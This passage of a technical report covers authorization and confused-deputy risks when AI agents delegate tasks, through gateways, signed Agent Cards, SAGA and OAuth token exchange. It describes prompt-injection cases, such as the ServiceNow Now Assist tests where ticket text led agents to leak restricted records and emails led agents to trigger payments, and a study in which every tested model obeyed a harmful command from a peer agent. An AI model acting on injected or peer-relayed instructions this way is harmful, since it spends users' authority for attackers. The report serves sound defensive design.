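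Surapani and colleagues give an example with more steps. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent holds a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm who called it but cannot discover that a stranger's email prompted the call. The review lists some differences from Hardy's compiler: a language model makes the decision and may decide differently next time, several parties hold parts of the authority, and the harmful request arrives inside a document.

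The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance describes a hypothetical confused deputy. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow, changes contracts and approves payments. The attack triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity.

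The scenario mixes two failures. An attacker who takes over a component and inherits its rights has broken in, whereas Hardy's user only made a request. Another scenario in the same guidance is closer to Hardy's case. An organisation lets an update agent write anywhere on its devices so that the agent can install patches. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both, although nobody has compromised any part of the system.

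### A commercial platform and some experiments

The best-documented case on a commercial platform comes from ServiceNow, whose software many organisations use to manage support tickets and other records. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni examined the agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, which can recruit each other when one cannot finish a task alone. When an administrator deploys agents to the same channel, ServiceNow puts them on the same team by default and marks them as available to one another, often without the administrator noticing.

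Costello set up two ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use, one to categorise tickets and the other to read and edit records. He also created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator ran the categorising agent, text that this user had placed in a ticket led it to bring in the second agent, and the contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads) was on throughout. In other tests, a user gained the administrator role and records were emailed out of the system.

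Unless someone configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, which is close to passing on the user's token within a single platform. By the formal test above, this case involves no confused deputy, because the administrator was entitled to read the restricted ticket, even though the request came from somebody else through the text of a ticket. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the problem more broadly, as injected content leading an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal, which covers this case. Running an agent with the user's rights therefore protects against a user who asks for too much, but it gives little protection to a user with broad rights whose agent reads other people's text.

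ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and revised its documentation. He accepted that the defaults were the cause, and in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) he called the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". He mainly advised splitting the agents into small teams and requiring a person's approval before powerful tools run. The evidence is one researcher's test on a configuration he chose, with no failure rate, though ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour. The test also comes from a company with a commercial interest, AppOmni, which announced a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents that November (AppOmni, 2025).

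Laboratory work suggests that models offer little resistance when a request comes from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) gave an agent a harmful command through a peer agent, and reports that 100.0% of the language models it tested carried out the command, with no jailbreak or prompt injection needed. The paper built the agents the same way as in its other scenarios, so a difference in design does not explain the result. The percentage is the share of models that complied, and does not measure how often each would comply over repeated runs. The test also covered only the models' own judgement, and a separate check on what each caller may request could still have blocked the command.

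*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) treats confused deputies and untrusted agents as risks that exist only where several agents work together. In its scenario, a user queries a web browser agent, which then messages an agent that controls a smart lock. The paper demonstrates a defence, SEAgent, with a policy that matches this path from one agent to the other. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that exceed a delegated scope in simulated environments and also argues for enforcement below the model. It describes an insider threat that needs only a configuration change, which whoever assembles the information an agent works from can already make. Together, these papers show that the failure is real and easy to produce, but they give no basis for estimating how often it happens in working systems.

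### When a separate agent makes things safer

Despite these failures, splitting privileged work off to a separate agent is a sound way to limit damage. The agent that reads emails and web pages is the one most exposed to malicious text, so it should not also hold the payment credentials. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the usual division, in which low-privilege agents fetch information, others review it, and a high-privilege agent takes the consequential actions. The six agencies also recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries and controls at each hand-over.

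Miller's work supports the argument. He objects to analyses that consider only permissions, because they treat every program as hostile and so overlook programs meant to restrict others. A small, simple program placed between a complicated program and a sensitive file can reliably limit what the complicated program does with the file.

Suppose the booking agent held a hospital payment card with a €5,000 limit. Moving the card to a payment agent inside the hospital would help if that agent accepted requests only from known callers, required a trip number, and kept each trip's total under €200. An attacker who used malicious text to take full control of the booking agent could then spend no more than €200 on any one trip. In the journey through the transport firm, by contrast, the amount the booking agent could cause to be spent rose from €200 to €5,000. The booking agent sends messages and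 holds no payment card in both cases, which differ only in what the receiving agent will do at its request.

Delegation improves safety when the delegating agent gives up a powerful tool and the receiving agent will do less with it for that caller than the caller could have done directly. It reduces safety when the receiving agent will do something that the caller's own gateway would have refused. Comparing what the delegating agent can do, directly or through other agents, before and after a proposed hand-over shows which case applies.

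Checking each caller is necessary, but in a longer chain it is not enough. The provider's agent might verify every request, find that the caller is the transport firm, a genuine customer that often collects fares from the hospital, and pay the €340. It would have confirmed the firm's identity, but it also needed to know which trip the payment was for and what the hospital allowed for it. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore requires that every hop's authority be cryptographically traceable to something a person granted.

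The check should also be independent of the messages it judges. If the receiving agent's model decides from the text alone whether a request is legitimate, a persuasive text can change the decision, and dividing the work between agents has only moved the vulnerability. *Trust propagation and structural containment* tests a pipeline of four agents that combines signed tokens, each valid for one task, with a policy check that does not rely on what the agents report. Its attack models include an attacker who has obtained the signing secret and can forge tokens. A valid signature is then no evidence that a request is legitimate, so the defence depends on the separate policy check and the confinement of the final agent. The paper also measures whether the attacked agent was compromised separately from whether a harmful action followed. This distinction matters for privilege separation, which accepts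 that the exposed agent will sometimes be fooled and tries to limit the resulting harm.

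## Checks at the delegating side's gateway

The hospital's gateway can treat the hand-over of a task to the transport firm as an action and allow or block it, although it cannot track the task inside the firm. It can check which agent is calling, which agent the call is for, and the content of the message. The hospital first has to make sure that every hand-over goes through the gateway.

### Getting hand-overs to the gateway

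An A2A client sends its messages to the address on the receiving agent's card, so an agent can bypass a gateway by accident. Jinno, a consultant at Classmethod, ran into this in July 2026 while testing AgentCore Gateway, a product of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A customer support agent handed questions to two remote agents behind the gateway, one for orders and one for technical help. It fetched both agents' cards through the gateway but then sent its messages straight to the agents, because each card listed the agent's own address (*I tried out the Agent Target of AgentCore Gateway*, 2026). The customer still got a correct answer, and the problem showed up only in a log of the destination addresses.

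Jinno fixed it by changing the address on each card to the gateway's. Some gateways do this automatically. *Connect to an agent*, a guide to the Agentic AI Foundation's agentgateway project, shows a card on which the gateway has replaced the address with its own. Since a card can list several addresses, the gateway has to replace all of them. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Agent Card Policy* describes a gateway that rewrites the addresses for the three official formats but doesn't change the addresses for custom formats. A client that supports a custom format could still bypass the gateway.

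A corrected card only guides agents that follow it, so Jinno added a rule that made the order agent refuse every caller except the gateway. A direct call then failed with a "forbidden" error, while the same request through the gateway succeeded. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime targets* describes how to set up this kind of restriction.

The hospital cannot set such a rule on the transport firm's agent, but it can block the booking agent's network access to everything except the gateway. It can also keep the credential for the transport firm at the gateway, so that the booking agent holds nothing the firm would accept. According to AWS's *HTTP passthrough targets*, the gateway can support this arrangement for partners' agents by fetching an OAuth token or an API key and adding it to the outgoing request. Another setting forwards the caller's own token unchanged, which would remove this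 protection.

### Whom the agent may contact

The simplest rule is a list of permitted agents, or allowlist. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes one that is on by default. The gateway blocks any remote agent missing from the company's registry, and an administrator must authorise traffic to registered agents. The hospital's list should record each agent's address and the key its publisher signs with, because anyone can copy a name and a set of skills onto a card.

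The signature lets the gateway detect a forged or altered card. According to AG2, an agent framework, someone who swapped the card could send calls to another host, remove an authentication requirement, or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. The transport firm puts the card's contents into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, and signs it with its private key. The hospital's gateway puts the contents it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the firm's public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the address, the check fails. The gateway can still check the signature after the card has sat in a cache or passed through a registry, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only in transit.

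The gateway also needs rules about which signatures to accept. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature on an A2A card names its key and the address where a verifier can fetch it. If the gateway accepted keys from any address, a forger could sign a false card with their own key and the gateway would accept it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post on a gateway vendor's blog, says that the operator's trust policy must specify which issuers to accept, how to obtain keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when a publisher revokes a key or a card. Signing is optional in A2A, so the hospital has to decide whether to refuse unsigned cards.

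The address change described above invalidates the publisher's signature on the card, so the gateway should verify the original card before it changes anything. The booking agent then has to trust the gateway's copy, which the gateway could sign with its own key.

AGNTCY goes further with an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the card and ties it to an identity, such as one from the company's own sign-in system. AGNTCY cautions that a valid badge establishes only who published the agent, and that trusting the publisher is a separate decision. Neither a badge nor a signature shows whether the agent does what its card describes.

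### Rules on the pair and on the message

Once the gateway has established both identities, it can apply a rule to the pair. Jinno wrote a rule barring one caller from the order agent, and the gateway blocked that caller's message to the order agent but let its message to the technical agent through. The policy system had rejected the rule until Jinno supplied a schema (a description of a request's fields) by hand, although AWS documents that its gateway automatically applies a default schema to A2A agents. Jinno attributed this to the feature's newness and expected AWS to fix it.

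A rule on the pair does not limit what one agent asks of the other. The same product can limit requests to tools well. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each MCP tool becomes an action with typed inputs that a rule can test, and gives the example of a rule that lets an agent process a refund only if it is below $500. The hospital could limit the fare of an €85 taxi in the same way. But the schema that Jinno wrote for A2A has a method name and a list of message parts that contain text. It has no field for an amount, so a rule has nothing to compare with €200.

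The gateway can still check the text. AWS's guardrails are classifiers that look for harmful content, sensitive information or signs of prompt injection. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that they return scores between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with a threshold. Jinno applied such a filter to the text of A2A messages and confirmed that the gateway blocked violent ones. A hospital could use one to look for patient details, but any threshold will let some through and block some harmless requests. Labels that mark where data came from would make the decision depend less on wording.

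A gateway that finds a problem can refuse the message or hold it for a person. A refusal is quick, but the booking agent's model may rephrase the request and try again, and the new wording may score below the threshold, so it makes sense to count refusals and hold the task after a few. AGNTCY's policy system can already hold tool calls. When a rule has the "Needs Approval" flag, the system stops the call, sends a registered device a notification with the caller, the receiving service and the tool, and waits a short time for an answer. A notification about an A2A message would have no tool to show, so the person would have to judge the text.

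### What the products enforce

Vendors describe their gateways in broad terms, but their technical documentation describes more limited handling of A2A messages. Google Cloud says its gateway secures and governs connectivity for "all agentic interactions". Microsoft promised "complete visibility for AI agents" when it announced A2A support, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes a product that "routes and secures any agentic traffic".

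| Gateway | What it does with A2A traffic | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | Routes messages, replaces the address on the card, logs the A2A method | The logged method is the same whatever the work is |
| Google Cloud | Checks whether the calling agent may contact the receiver; can screen content with a separate service | Extracts request attributes for MCP traffic only |
| Microsoft | Applies its general API policies, can require a key, replaces the address on the card | In preview; JSON-RPC only; cannot deserialise outgoing response bodies |
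| AWS | Forwards messages unchanged; can apply rules and guardrails | Custom code that inspects requests and replies does not work with streaming |

According to Google Cloud's documentation, an administrator can restrict an agent to particular MCP tools or to read-only tools, but for other protocols the gateway's minimum role is to pass traffic through securely. An administrator can also run the access check in an audit-only mode, which records violations without blocking them.

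Companies can add their own checks. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes how the gateway can send a request to an outside service that inspects, changes or blocks it. The hospital could write such a service to read A2A messages. Cerbos, which makes a policy engine for agentgateway, says the engine can also authorise hand-overs between agents. It says the information agentgateway passes to the engine includes claims from the caller's token, MCP tool names and details of the destination. Of these, only the caller's claims and the destination details apply to a hand-over.

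The vendors' broad claims are true if "interactions" and "traffic" mean the requests and replies that pass through the gateway. The claims do not cover the work the receiving agent does in response to an A2A message, which none of these products can check from the hospital's side.

Microsoft's last limit matters even for the reply, because a rule cannot extract a field such as a price from a response the gateway does not parse. Streaming causes a similar problem at AWS, where Jinno found that the gateway could suppress output when a reply arrived in one piece but not when it was streamed.

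### SAGA: access between pairs of agents

With these products, the two companies manage their lists separately. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which both sides register with a central service and each agent's owner decides who may contact it. The paper calls this service the Provider, but this report calls it the registry because the hospital example already has a payment provider.

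A person first opens an account with the registry, which verifies their identity through an outside service. Only verified people can register agents, so an agent cannot register copies of itself. For each agent, the owner supplies an address, public keys, a contact policy and a stock of one-time keys. The contact policy lists patterns of permitted callers and how many one-time keys each caller may use. If several patterns match, the most specific one applies. For example, the transport firm could allow 15 keys to the hospital's booking agent and 10 to any other agent at the hospital.

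To contact the firm's agent, the booking agent asks the registry. The registry checks the firm's contact policy and, if the caller is permitted and has keys left, returns the firm's address, certificates and a one-time key. The booking agent verifies the owner's signatures and connects directly to the firm's agent, and each side checks the other's certificate.

The two agents then use Diffie–Hellman key exchange to compute a shared secret that nobody else can work out. The firm's agent has a secret number *x*, from which it computed the one-time key *gˣ*, and the booking agent has a secret number *y*, from which it computed its own public key *gʸ*. Each combines its secret number with the other's public key, and both arrive at *gˣʸ*. The firm's agent derives an encryption key from this shared secret and uses it to encrypt an access token, which it sends to the booking agent. The token specifies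 the booking agent's public key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The booking agent attaches the token to every message, and the firm's agent refuses it if it has expired, has exceeded its request limit or belongs to another agent.

The registry takes no part in the conversation, which keeps the cost down. For a given number of requests, the added delay is roughly:

```
delay = (round trip to the registry + cryptography) × ⌈requests ÷ quota⌉
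```

The brackets mean rounding up. With a quota of 10, a conversation of 100 requests has to contact the registry ten times. With a quota of 100 it does so only once, but an attacker who took over the booking agent could then send up to 100 requests before having to contact the registry again. The key budget limits the total, so 15 keys with a quota of 10 allow at most 150 requests until the owner raises the budget.

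Syros and colleagues tested the system with agents that scheduled meetings, filed expenses and wrote a blog post together. With the two agents and the registry on three continents and a quota of 10, the system added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, less than 0.6% in every case. All the agents completed their tasks.

In tests, the system blocked seven of eight attacks, including a connection without a valid certificate, a token stolen from another agent and a caller outside the contact policy. These results mainly confirm that the software performs the checks in its design, since the tests assumed that attackers could not break the cryptography, steal a user's credentials or pass the human verification. In the eighth attack, a malicious agent had a valid token, and the system accepted its messages until the token expired or ran out, or until the owner blocked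 the agent.

The eighth case is closest to the hospital's, although nobody in the hospital's case is malicious. The booking agent would have a valid token for the transport firm, and the firm could have one for the payment provider. The tokens limit how long and how often one agent may contact another, but have no field for the work or its price. The contact policies cover only incoming requests, so the hospital would still need its own list of agents that the booking agent may call.

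Everyone in the system also depends on the registry. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) notes that SAGA's central service stores the agents' details and enforces their contact policies. The original threat model assumes that this service follows the rules, even if it might try to learn who contacts whom. Competing companies may find it hard to agree on who should run it.

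### Declaring the operation

None of these checks gives the gateway the name of an operation. AGNTCY proposes to add one through A2A's extension mechanism. The sender would put a declaration into the message's free-form metadata and activate the extension with an HTTP header. In AGNTCY's format, the hospital's message could include:

```json
"metadata": {
  "https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
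    "skillId": "patient-journey",
    "actions": ["book"],
    "resources": ["journey:7041"]
  }
}
```

The hospital's gateway could then allow or refuse skills by name, for example allowing `book` for patient journeys and refusing `cancel`. It could also refuse any message without a declaration. The transport firm's agent would check the declared skill against its own policy before starting work. The declaration would let it apply the separate permissions that an Agent Card allows for each skill. The agent would also compare the declaration with the work apparently requested in the text. If that work went beyond the declared skill, the agent would reject the message or pause the task until somebody authorised the rest.

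This second comparison is needed because the text and the declaration can disagree. A message could declare one booking while its text asks for two. The gateway would approve the declared booking, and only an agent that understood the text could catch the difference.

AGNTCY requires that a declaration only narrow what the caller could already do. The receiving agent should do only what both the caller's existing rights and the declared operation allow. Suppose the transport firm's agent declares to the payment provider's agent that it wants to debit the hospital's account. The provider's agent should treat this as a limit on the request and still check whether the firm has any right to make that debit.

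If the provider's agent instead treated the declaration as proof of that right, any caller could write its own permission into a message. The provider's agent would then use its own €5,000 debit right for whoever asked, and callers could use the extension for escalation, meaning to gain rights that nobody granted them. A2A's guide to extensions tells agents to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted and forbids extensions that bypass an agent's main security controls.

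The proposal was still a sketch in August 2026. AGNTCY stated that no such extension was registered, and the web address in its example is a placeholder. An agent that does not support the extension would ignore the declaration and behave as it does now.

### The €340 charge again

Suppose the hospital had all these checks in place when the booking agent asked for the wheelchair vehicle.

| Check | What it would find | Result |
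|---|---|---|
| Forced route through the gateway | The message arrives at the gateway | Goes on to the other checks |
| List of permitted agents | The transport firm is on it | Allowed |
| Signature on the Agent Card | Genuine | Allowed |
| Rule for the pair | The booking agent may contact the firm | Allowed |
| Content filter | Two places, a time, a wheelchair and a €200 limit | Allowed |
| SAGA token | Valid, with requests left | Allowed |
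| Declared operation | Book a patient journey | Allowed |
| Hold for a person | A reasonable request with no price yet | Probably allowed |

Every check would work correctly, but the hospital would still pay €340, because the gateway allows or refuses the hand-over before there is a price. To be sure of stopping the charge at this point, the hospital would have to refuse every hand-over without a fixed cost, which would also stop the journeys that would have cost less than €200.

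A list of permitted agents controls which agents the booking agent can ask. If the hospital keeps the transport firm on the list, the booking agent has access to everything the firm's agent can do for it, including the debit. Removing the firm would block all of it. The payment provider's agent does not need to be on the list, because the booking agent never contacts it.

The hospital could do better by splitting the hand-over into a request for a quotation and a booking. Its gateway would let the booking agent declare `quote` freely but allow `book` only with a price of at most €200. If the firm's agent quoted €340, the gateway would refuse the booking. The companies would have to add a price field, which AGNTCY's sketch lacks, and the hospital's gateway would have to compare the price in the booking with the one in the quotation. The firm would also have to ensure that a request for a quotation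 cannot book a vehicle or trigger a payment.

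## Passing the user's and the agents' identities along the chain

When the transport firm's agent asks the payment provider's agent to collect €340, the provider's agent can verify the firm but not the nurse, because each agent authenticates only its immediate caller. The nurse signed in to the hospital's systems, and the booking agent authenticated itself to the transport firm, but neither the hospital nor the firm passed on the result of its check.

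Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. At each hop, the delegating agent may shorten or rephrase the task or leave out part of its context. The last agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies a running program but no person. The service can authenticate the call, but nothing connects it to what the person authorised. The review notes that the service at the end of the chain, which is best placed to refuse a call, can often identify only the credential's holder, though it does not treat long chains as unsafe in themselves.

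If the nurse's identity reached the payment system, the provider could confirm that somebody at the hospital had asked for the journey before debiting the hospital's account. The hospital could also trace the debit to her request, which it can't do from a log that lists only the provider's agent.

### Token exchange

OAuth already has a standard way to identify both a user and an agent in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) describes how a program sends one or two tokens to an authorization server, a service that issues tokens, and gets back a new token for a particular use. Suppose for now that the hospital, the transport firm and the payment provider all rely on the same authorization server.

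The provider's agent has received a token along with the transport firm's request, and it wants to call the payment system. It sends the server a request with these fields:

```
grant_type:          urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token:       (the token that came with the firm's request)
subject_token_type:  urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token:         (the provider's agent's own token)
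actor_token_type:    urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience:            payment-system
scope:               debit
```

The subject token represents the person the agent is acting for, and the actor token represents the agent. The last two fields specify where the agent wants to use the new token and what access it wants there.

The server normally authenticates the agent first, because otherwise anyone who stole one token could trade it for others. The server then checks both tokens and applies its own policy, which can use an entry called `may_act`. If the nurse's token has a `may_act` entry for the booking agent, the server can refuse any other program that tries to exchange it. If the server agrees to the exchange, it returns the new token, its type and usually its lifetime, which is one minute in one of the standard's examples.

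The actor token is optional. With only the nurse's token, the server can issue a token that lets the agent impersonate her, and the service that receives it cannot tell the agent from the nurse. With both tokens, the server can issue one that lists the nurse as the subject and the agent as the party acting for her. The standard calls this delegation and leaves the decision to the server's policy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. Agents now often act indistinguishably from their users, which leaves gaps in accountability.

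In the hospital's case, the record builds up over three exchanges:

| Agent that requests the exchange | Subject token | Service that accepts the new token | Actors in the new token, latest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | The nurse's own token | Transport firm's agent | Booking agent |
| Transport firm's agent | The token from the booking agent | Payment provider's agent | Transport firm's agent, booking agent |
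| Payment provider's agent | The token from the transport firm's agent | Payment system | Provider's agent, transport firm's agent, booking agent |

The last token, once decoded, could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363660,
  "sub": "nurse-218@hospital.example",
  "scope": "debit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.provider.example",
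    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agent.transport.example",
      "act": {
        "sub": "https://booking.hospital.example"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim. The top-level claims identify the issuer (`iss`), the audience (`aud`) and the nurse as subject (`sub`), and give the scope and the times of issue and expiry in seconds. The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, the provider's agent. Each nested `act` claim identifies the previous actor, so the booking agent, which acted first, is the most deeply nested.

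An `act` claim holds only identities, so an expiry time or an audience inside it would have no meaning. Only the server that issued the token signs it. The payment system gets no separate proof that the booking agent took part, so it has to trust the server to have copied the history correctly.

### Whether earlier agents count in a decision

Jones and colleagues require a service that receives this token, such as a payment system, to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions."

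The payment system can therefore consider the nurse, the scope and the provider's agent. It can log the other two agents, but it may not use the transport firm's involvement as a reason to refuse the debit, or look up and apply the booking agent's €200 limit. Without this rule, a company could lose access to a partner's service merely by putting one more program of its own in the path. But the rule also means that the limit has to reach the payment system some other way. The server could write it among the top-level claims at the first exchange, when the booking agent is still the current actor.

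The standard permits a nested history, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that it has no common rules for how servers preserve, extend, disclose and validate that history. Their draft defines six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it. The transport firm might prefer partial disclosure, because the full chain would reveal its subcontractors to the payment provider. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent actors across token types or to classify what kind of party an actor is. Both are individual drafts, which can be submitted without a working group's endorsement.

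By design, an exchange happens once and does not link the old token with the new one. If the hospital withdraws the nurse's token after the first hop, the tokens that descend from it normally stay valid until they expire. A token also has only one subject, so if a ward shares the booking agent in a group chat, somebody has to decide whose name goes into `sub`. South points out that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a whole team.

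### Tying a token to one service and one caller

To restrict a token's audience, the booking agent names the transport firm's agent as the destination when it requests the token. A separate OAuth standard, RFC 8707, defines a field for this, and the authorization server writes the destination into `aud`. The transport firm's agent therefore can't present this token to the payment provider. It has to request an exchange, which lets the authorization server apply its policy and add an actor to the record. The protection is weaker when an agent requests several scopes at several services at once. According to Jones and colleagues, this is in effect a request for all of those scopes at all of those services. An agent that requested `read` and `debit` at the hospital's diary and the payment system would be asking for permission to debit at both.

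Proof of possession protects against a thief who copies a token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A sender-constrained token works only for a caller that holds a particular private key. In the OAuth version, called DPoP, the server records a fingerprint of the caller's public key in the token. The caller then signs a small proof for each request, covering details such as the method and the address, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief with the token but not the key can't produce the proof. However, Surapani and colleagues note that proof of possession does not show that a language model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. A booking agent misled by a malicious email would still sign its requests with a valid key.

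Lotfi and colleagues conclude that suitable mechanisms exist, such as token exchange, audience restriction and sender-constrained tokens. But the protocols between agents treat these as optional, so an agent cannot assume that its partner uses them.

### Crossing from one company to another

In practice, the hospital, the transport firm and the payment provider would each have their own authorization server, which recognizes its own users and accepts its own tokens. South judges that the existing OAuth framework works well inside one trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short across domains or when agents work on their own for a long time.

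Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way to cross the boundary with two existing OAuth mechanisms. Their document is a draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. For the first hop it would work like this:

1. The booking agent finds the address of the transport firm's authorization server.
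2. It asks the hospital's server to exchange its token for an authorization grant, a signed statement meant for the firm's server.
3. The hospital's server returns the grant.
4. The booking agent presents the grant to the firm's server.
5. The firm's server checks the signature with the hospital's public key and issues an access token of its own.
6. The booking agent uses that token to call the firm's agent.

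The firm's server can do the fifth step only if the two companies have already agreed that it will accept the hospital's keys. It must also refuse the request if it cannot identify the subject, which is a problem here because the firm probably has no account for the nurse. The firm could treat all hospital staff as one customer account. The journey could then go ahead, but the nurse's identity would be lost again unless the server copied her identifier into another claim.

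The draft lets both servers rewrite claims as they pass them on. In one of its examples, the same person is `johndoe@a.example` in one company and `doe.john@b.example` in the other. In another, a bank removes a customer's account type before contacting a payment gateway but keeps the transaction limit, because the gateway needs only the limit. The hospital could likewise replace the nurse's name with a staff number and include a limit of €200. But the draft does not define a format for such claims, and the two sides have to agree on what the claims mean, such as whether the €200 applies to a trip or to each debit.

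At the second boundary, the transport firm's agent becomes the client and repeats the procedure with the payment provider's server. The draft recommends that each grant be usable at only one server, so that the firm's server can't reuse the hospital's grant at the provider. This precaution is sensible, but it means the provider receives a grant signed by the transport firm and learns about the nurse only from the firm, even though the money is the hospital's. If the firm's server put the wrong hospital in the grant, the provider would have no hospital signature to check it against. The provider could ask for one, since it already has a relationship with the hospital, but the companies would have to design that themselves.

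The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could exchange it for an access token. The draft suggests short lifetimes, single-use grants, and authentication of the agent that presents them. It also advises the receiving company's server not to issue refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. With a refresh token, the booking agent could keep its access to the transport firm after the nurse had logged out or the hospital had withdrawn her rights. Without refresh tokens, a task that runs for days, such as a series of trips to a clinic, needs a new grant from the hospital whenever the old one is no longer usable.

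Surapani and colleagues list five problems that remain unresolved when a chain crosses organisations: whose claims to believe, how quickly partners learn that a claim is no longer valid, how to translate one company's permissions into another's, how much of the chain to reveal, and who is liable for harm. Identity chaining gives companies a workable way to decide whose claims to believe, because their servers accept the keys they have agreed on. Companies still have to translate permissions and decide how much of the chain to reveal. Short-lived grants reduce the damage from a stale claim but don't notify the partner of the change. Liability has to be settled in contracts.

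### When both companies trust the same sign-in service

The nurse is easier to identify if she already uses the transport firm's website. Many companies let their staff sign in to outside software through the company's own identity provider, which is called single sign-on. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on this arrangement. The booking agent sends the hospital's identity provider proof that the nurse has signed in, and the provider returns a grant that the agent can present to the transport firm's authorization server. That server already trusts the provider for sign-in and may well have an account for her.

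The pattern, informally called Cross-App Access, suits a company whose staff use a known set of outside applications. It doesn't help with the second hop, because the nurse has no reason to sign in to the payment provider.

### Agents that nobody has registered

In ordinary OAuth, a developer also has to register a program with the server, and receives an identifier that works only at that server. This was manageable when developers chose their integrations in advance, but an agent may find a new partner during a task. MCP at first relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any program register itself. South calls this a critical security flaw because it fills the server with anonymous clients.

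Client ID Metadata Documents are an alternative that requires no advance registration. The agent's identifier is a web address, from which the server fetches a short document with the agent's name and the details the server needs to interact with it. The server can base its decision on who controls the web domain. The OAuth working group at the IETF adopted the idea as a draft in 2025. The document identifies the agent's software, much as an Agent Card's address and publisher do, so the nurse's identity still has to travel in a token.

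*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) goes further and gives every agent its own cryptographic identity. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, objects that an identifier issued by one service is meaningless at another, and that a shared secret people must copy to a program will eventually be copied somewhere else. Under AAuth, the booking agent would have an address such as `aauth:booking@hospital.example` and sign every request with its own key. Any service could check the signature using the hospital's public keys, which are published at a standard place on the hospital's domain. A stolen token would be useless without the agent's private key.

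AAuth has four ways to grant access. In the simplest, the transport firm verifies the booking agent's signature and decides on that alone, without taking the nurse into account. In another, the firm handles authorisation itself, for example by asking the user to complete a step in a browser.

The remaining two add a person server, which the user or their organisation chooses to represent the user to everyone else. The booking agent would ask the transport firm for access and receive a signed description of the access it needs. It would take this to the hospital's person server, which would confirm the nurse's consent and return a token with her identity. If the firm has an access server (a separate service that applies the firm's rules), the person server gets the token from there instead.

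Unlike identity chaining, this can work without a prior agreement between the two companies. The firm ties each identity to the person server that vouched for it, so the same user number from another person server counts as a different person. But a stranger can run a person server, so the firm still has to decide which person servers to trust before it gives anyone credit.

The person server can also approve a mission, which is a plain-language description of what the agent intends to do, with a list of approved tools. It logs the agent's requests and judges whether each one fits the mission. Only the agent and the person server hold the full text. The tokens contain a reference to it, made of the approving server's address and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text). If the mission included the hospital's €200 limit, the transport firm would receive the hash but not the limit.

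### Why transaction tokens stay in one domain

Transaction tokens solve a similar problem inside a company. The IETF draft *Transaction Tokens* describes a token that preserves the user's identity, the identities of the programs involved and the authorisation context through a series of internal calls. At the transport firm, for instance, a single booking may pass from the agent to a search service, a price calculator and the dispatch system. Each could receive the same transaction token and check who started the request.

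The draft limits this to one trust domain, where services can rely on the token because they share an issuer and agree on what its contents mean. A payment provider has no such agreement with the transport firm's internal token service. The token may also describe the firm's internal programs, which the firm would not want to disclose. An agent that calls a service outside the domain therefore needs something like a grant, which the firm's server can address to one partner and strip of internal details.

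*Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026) proposes a way to carry the same information across several trust domains. The draft, by two Huawei engineers, is intended for informational status, so it would describe a method without becoming an IETF standard.

### How far each proposal had got

An IETF draft lasts at most six months unless its authors renew it, and its text can change at any time. Many never become standards. The proposals in this section stood as follows at their latest recorded dates in 2026:

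| Proposal | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Swaps tokens and records actors in `act` | Published standard since 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Carries the user into another company's domain | Approved and waiting for an editor before publication, August |
| Identity assertion grant | Uses a sign-in service that both sides trust | Working group draft, May |
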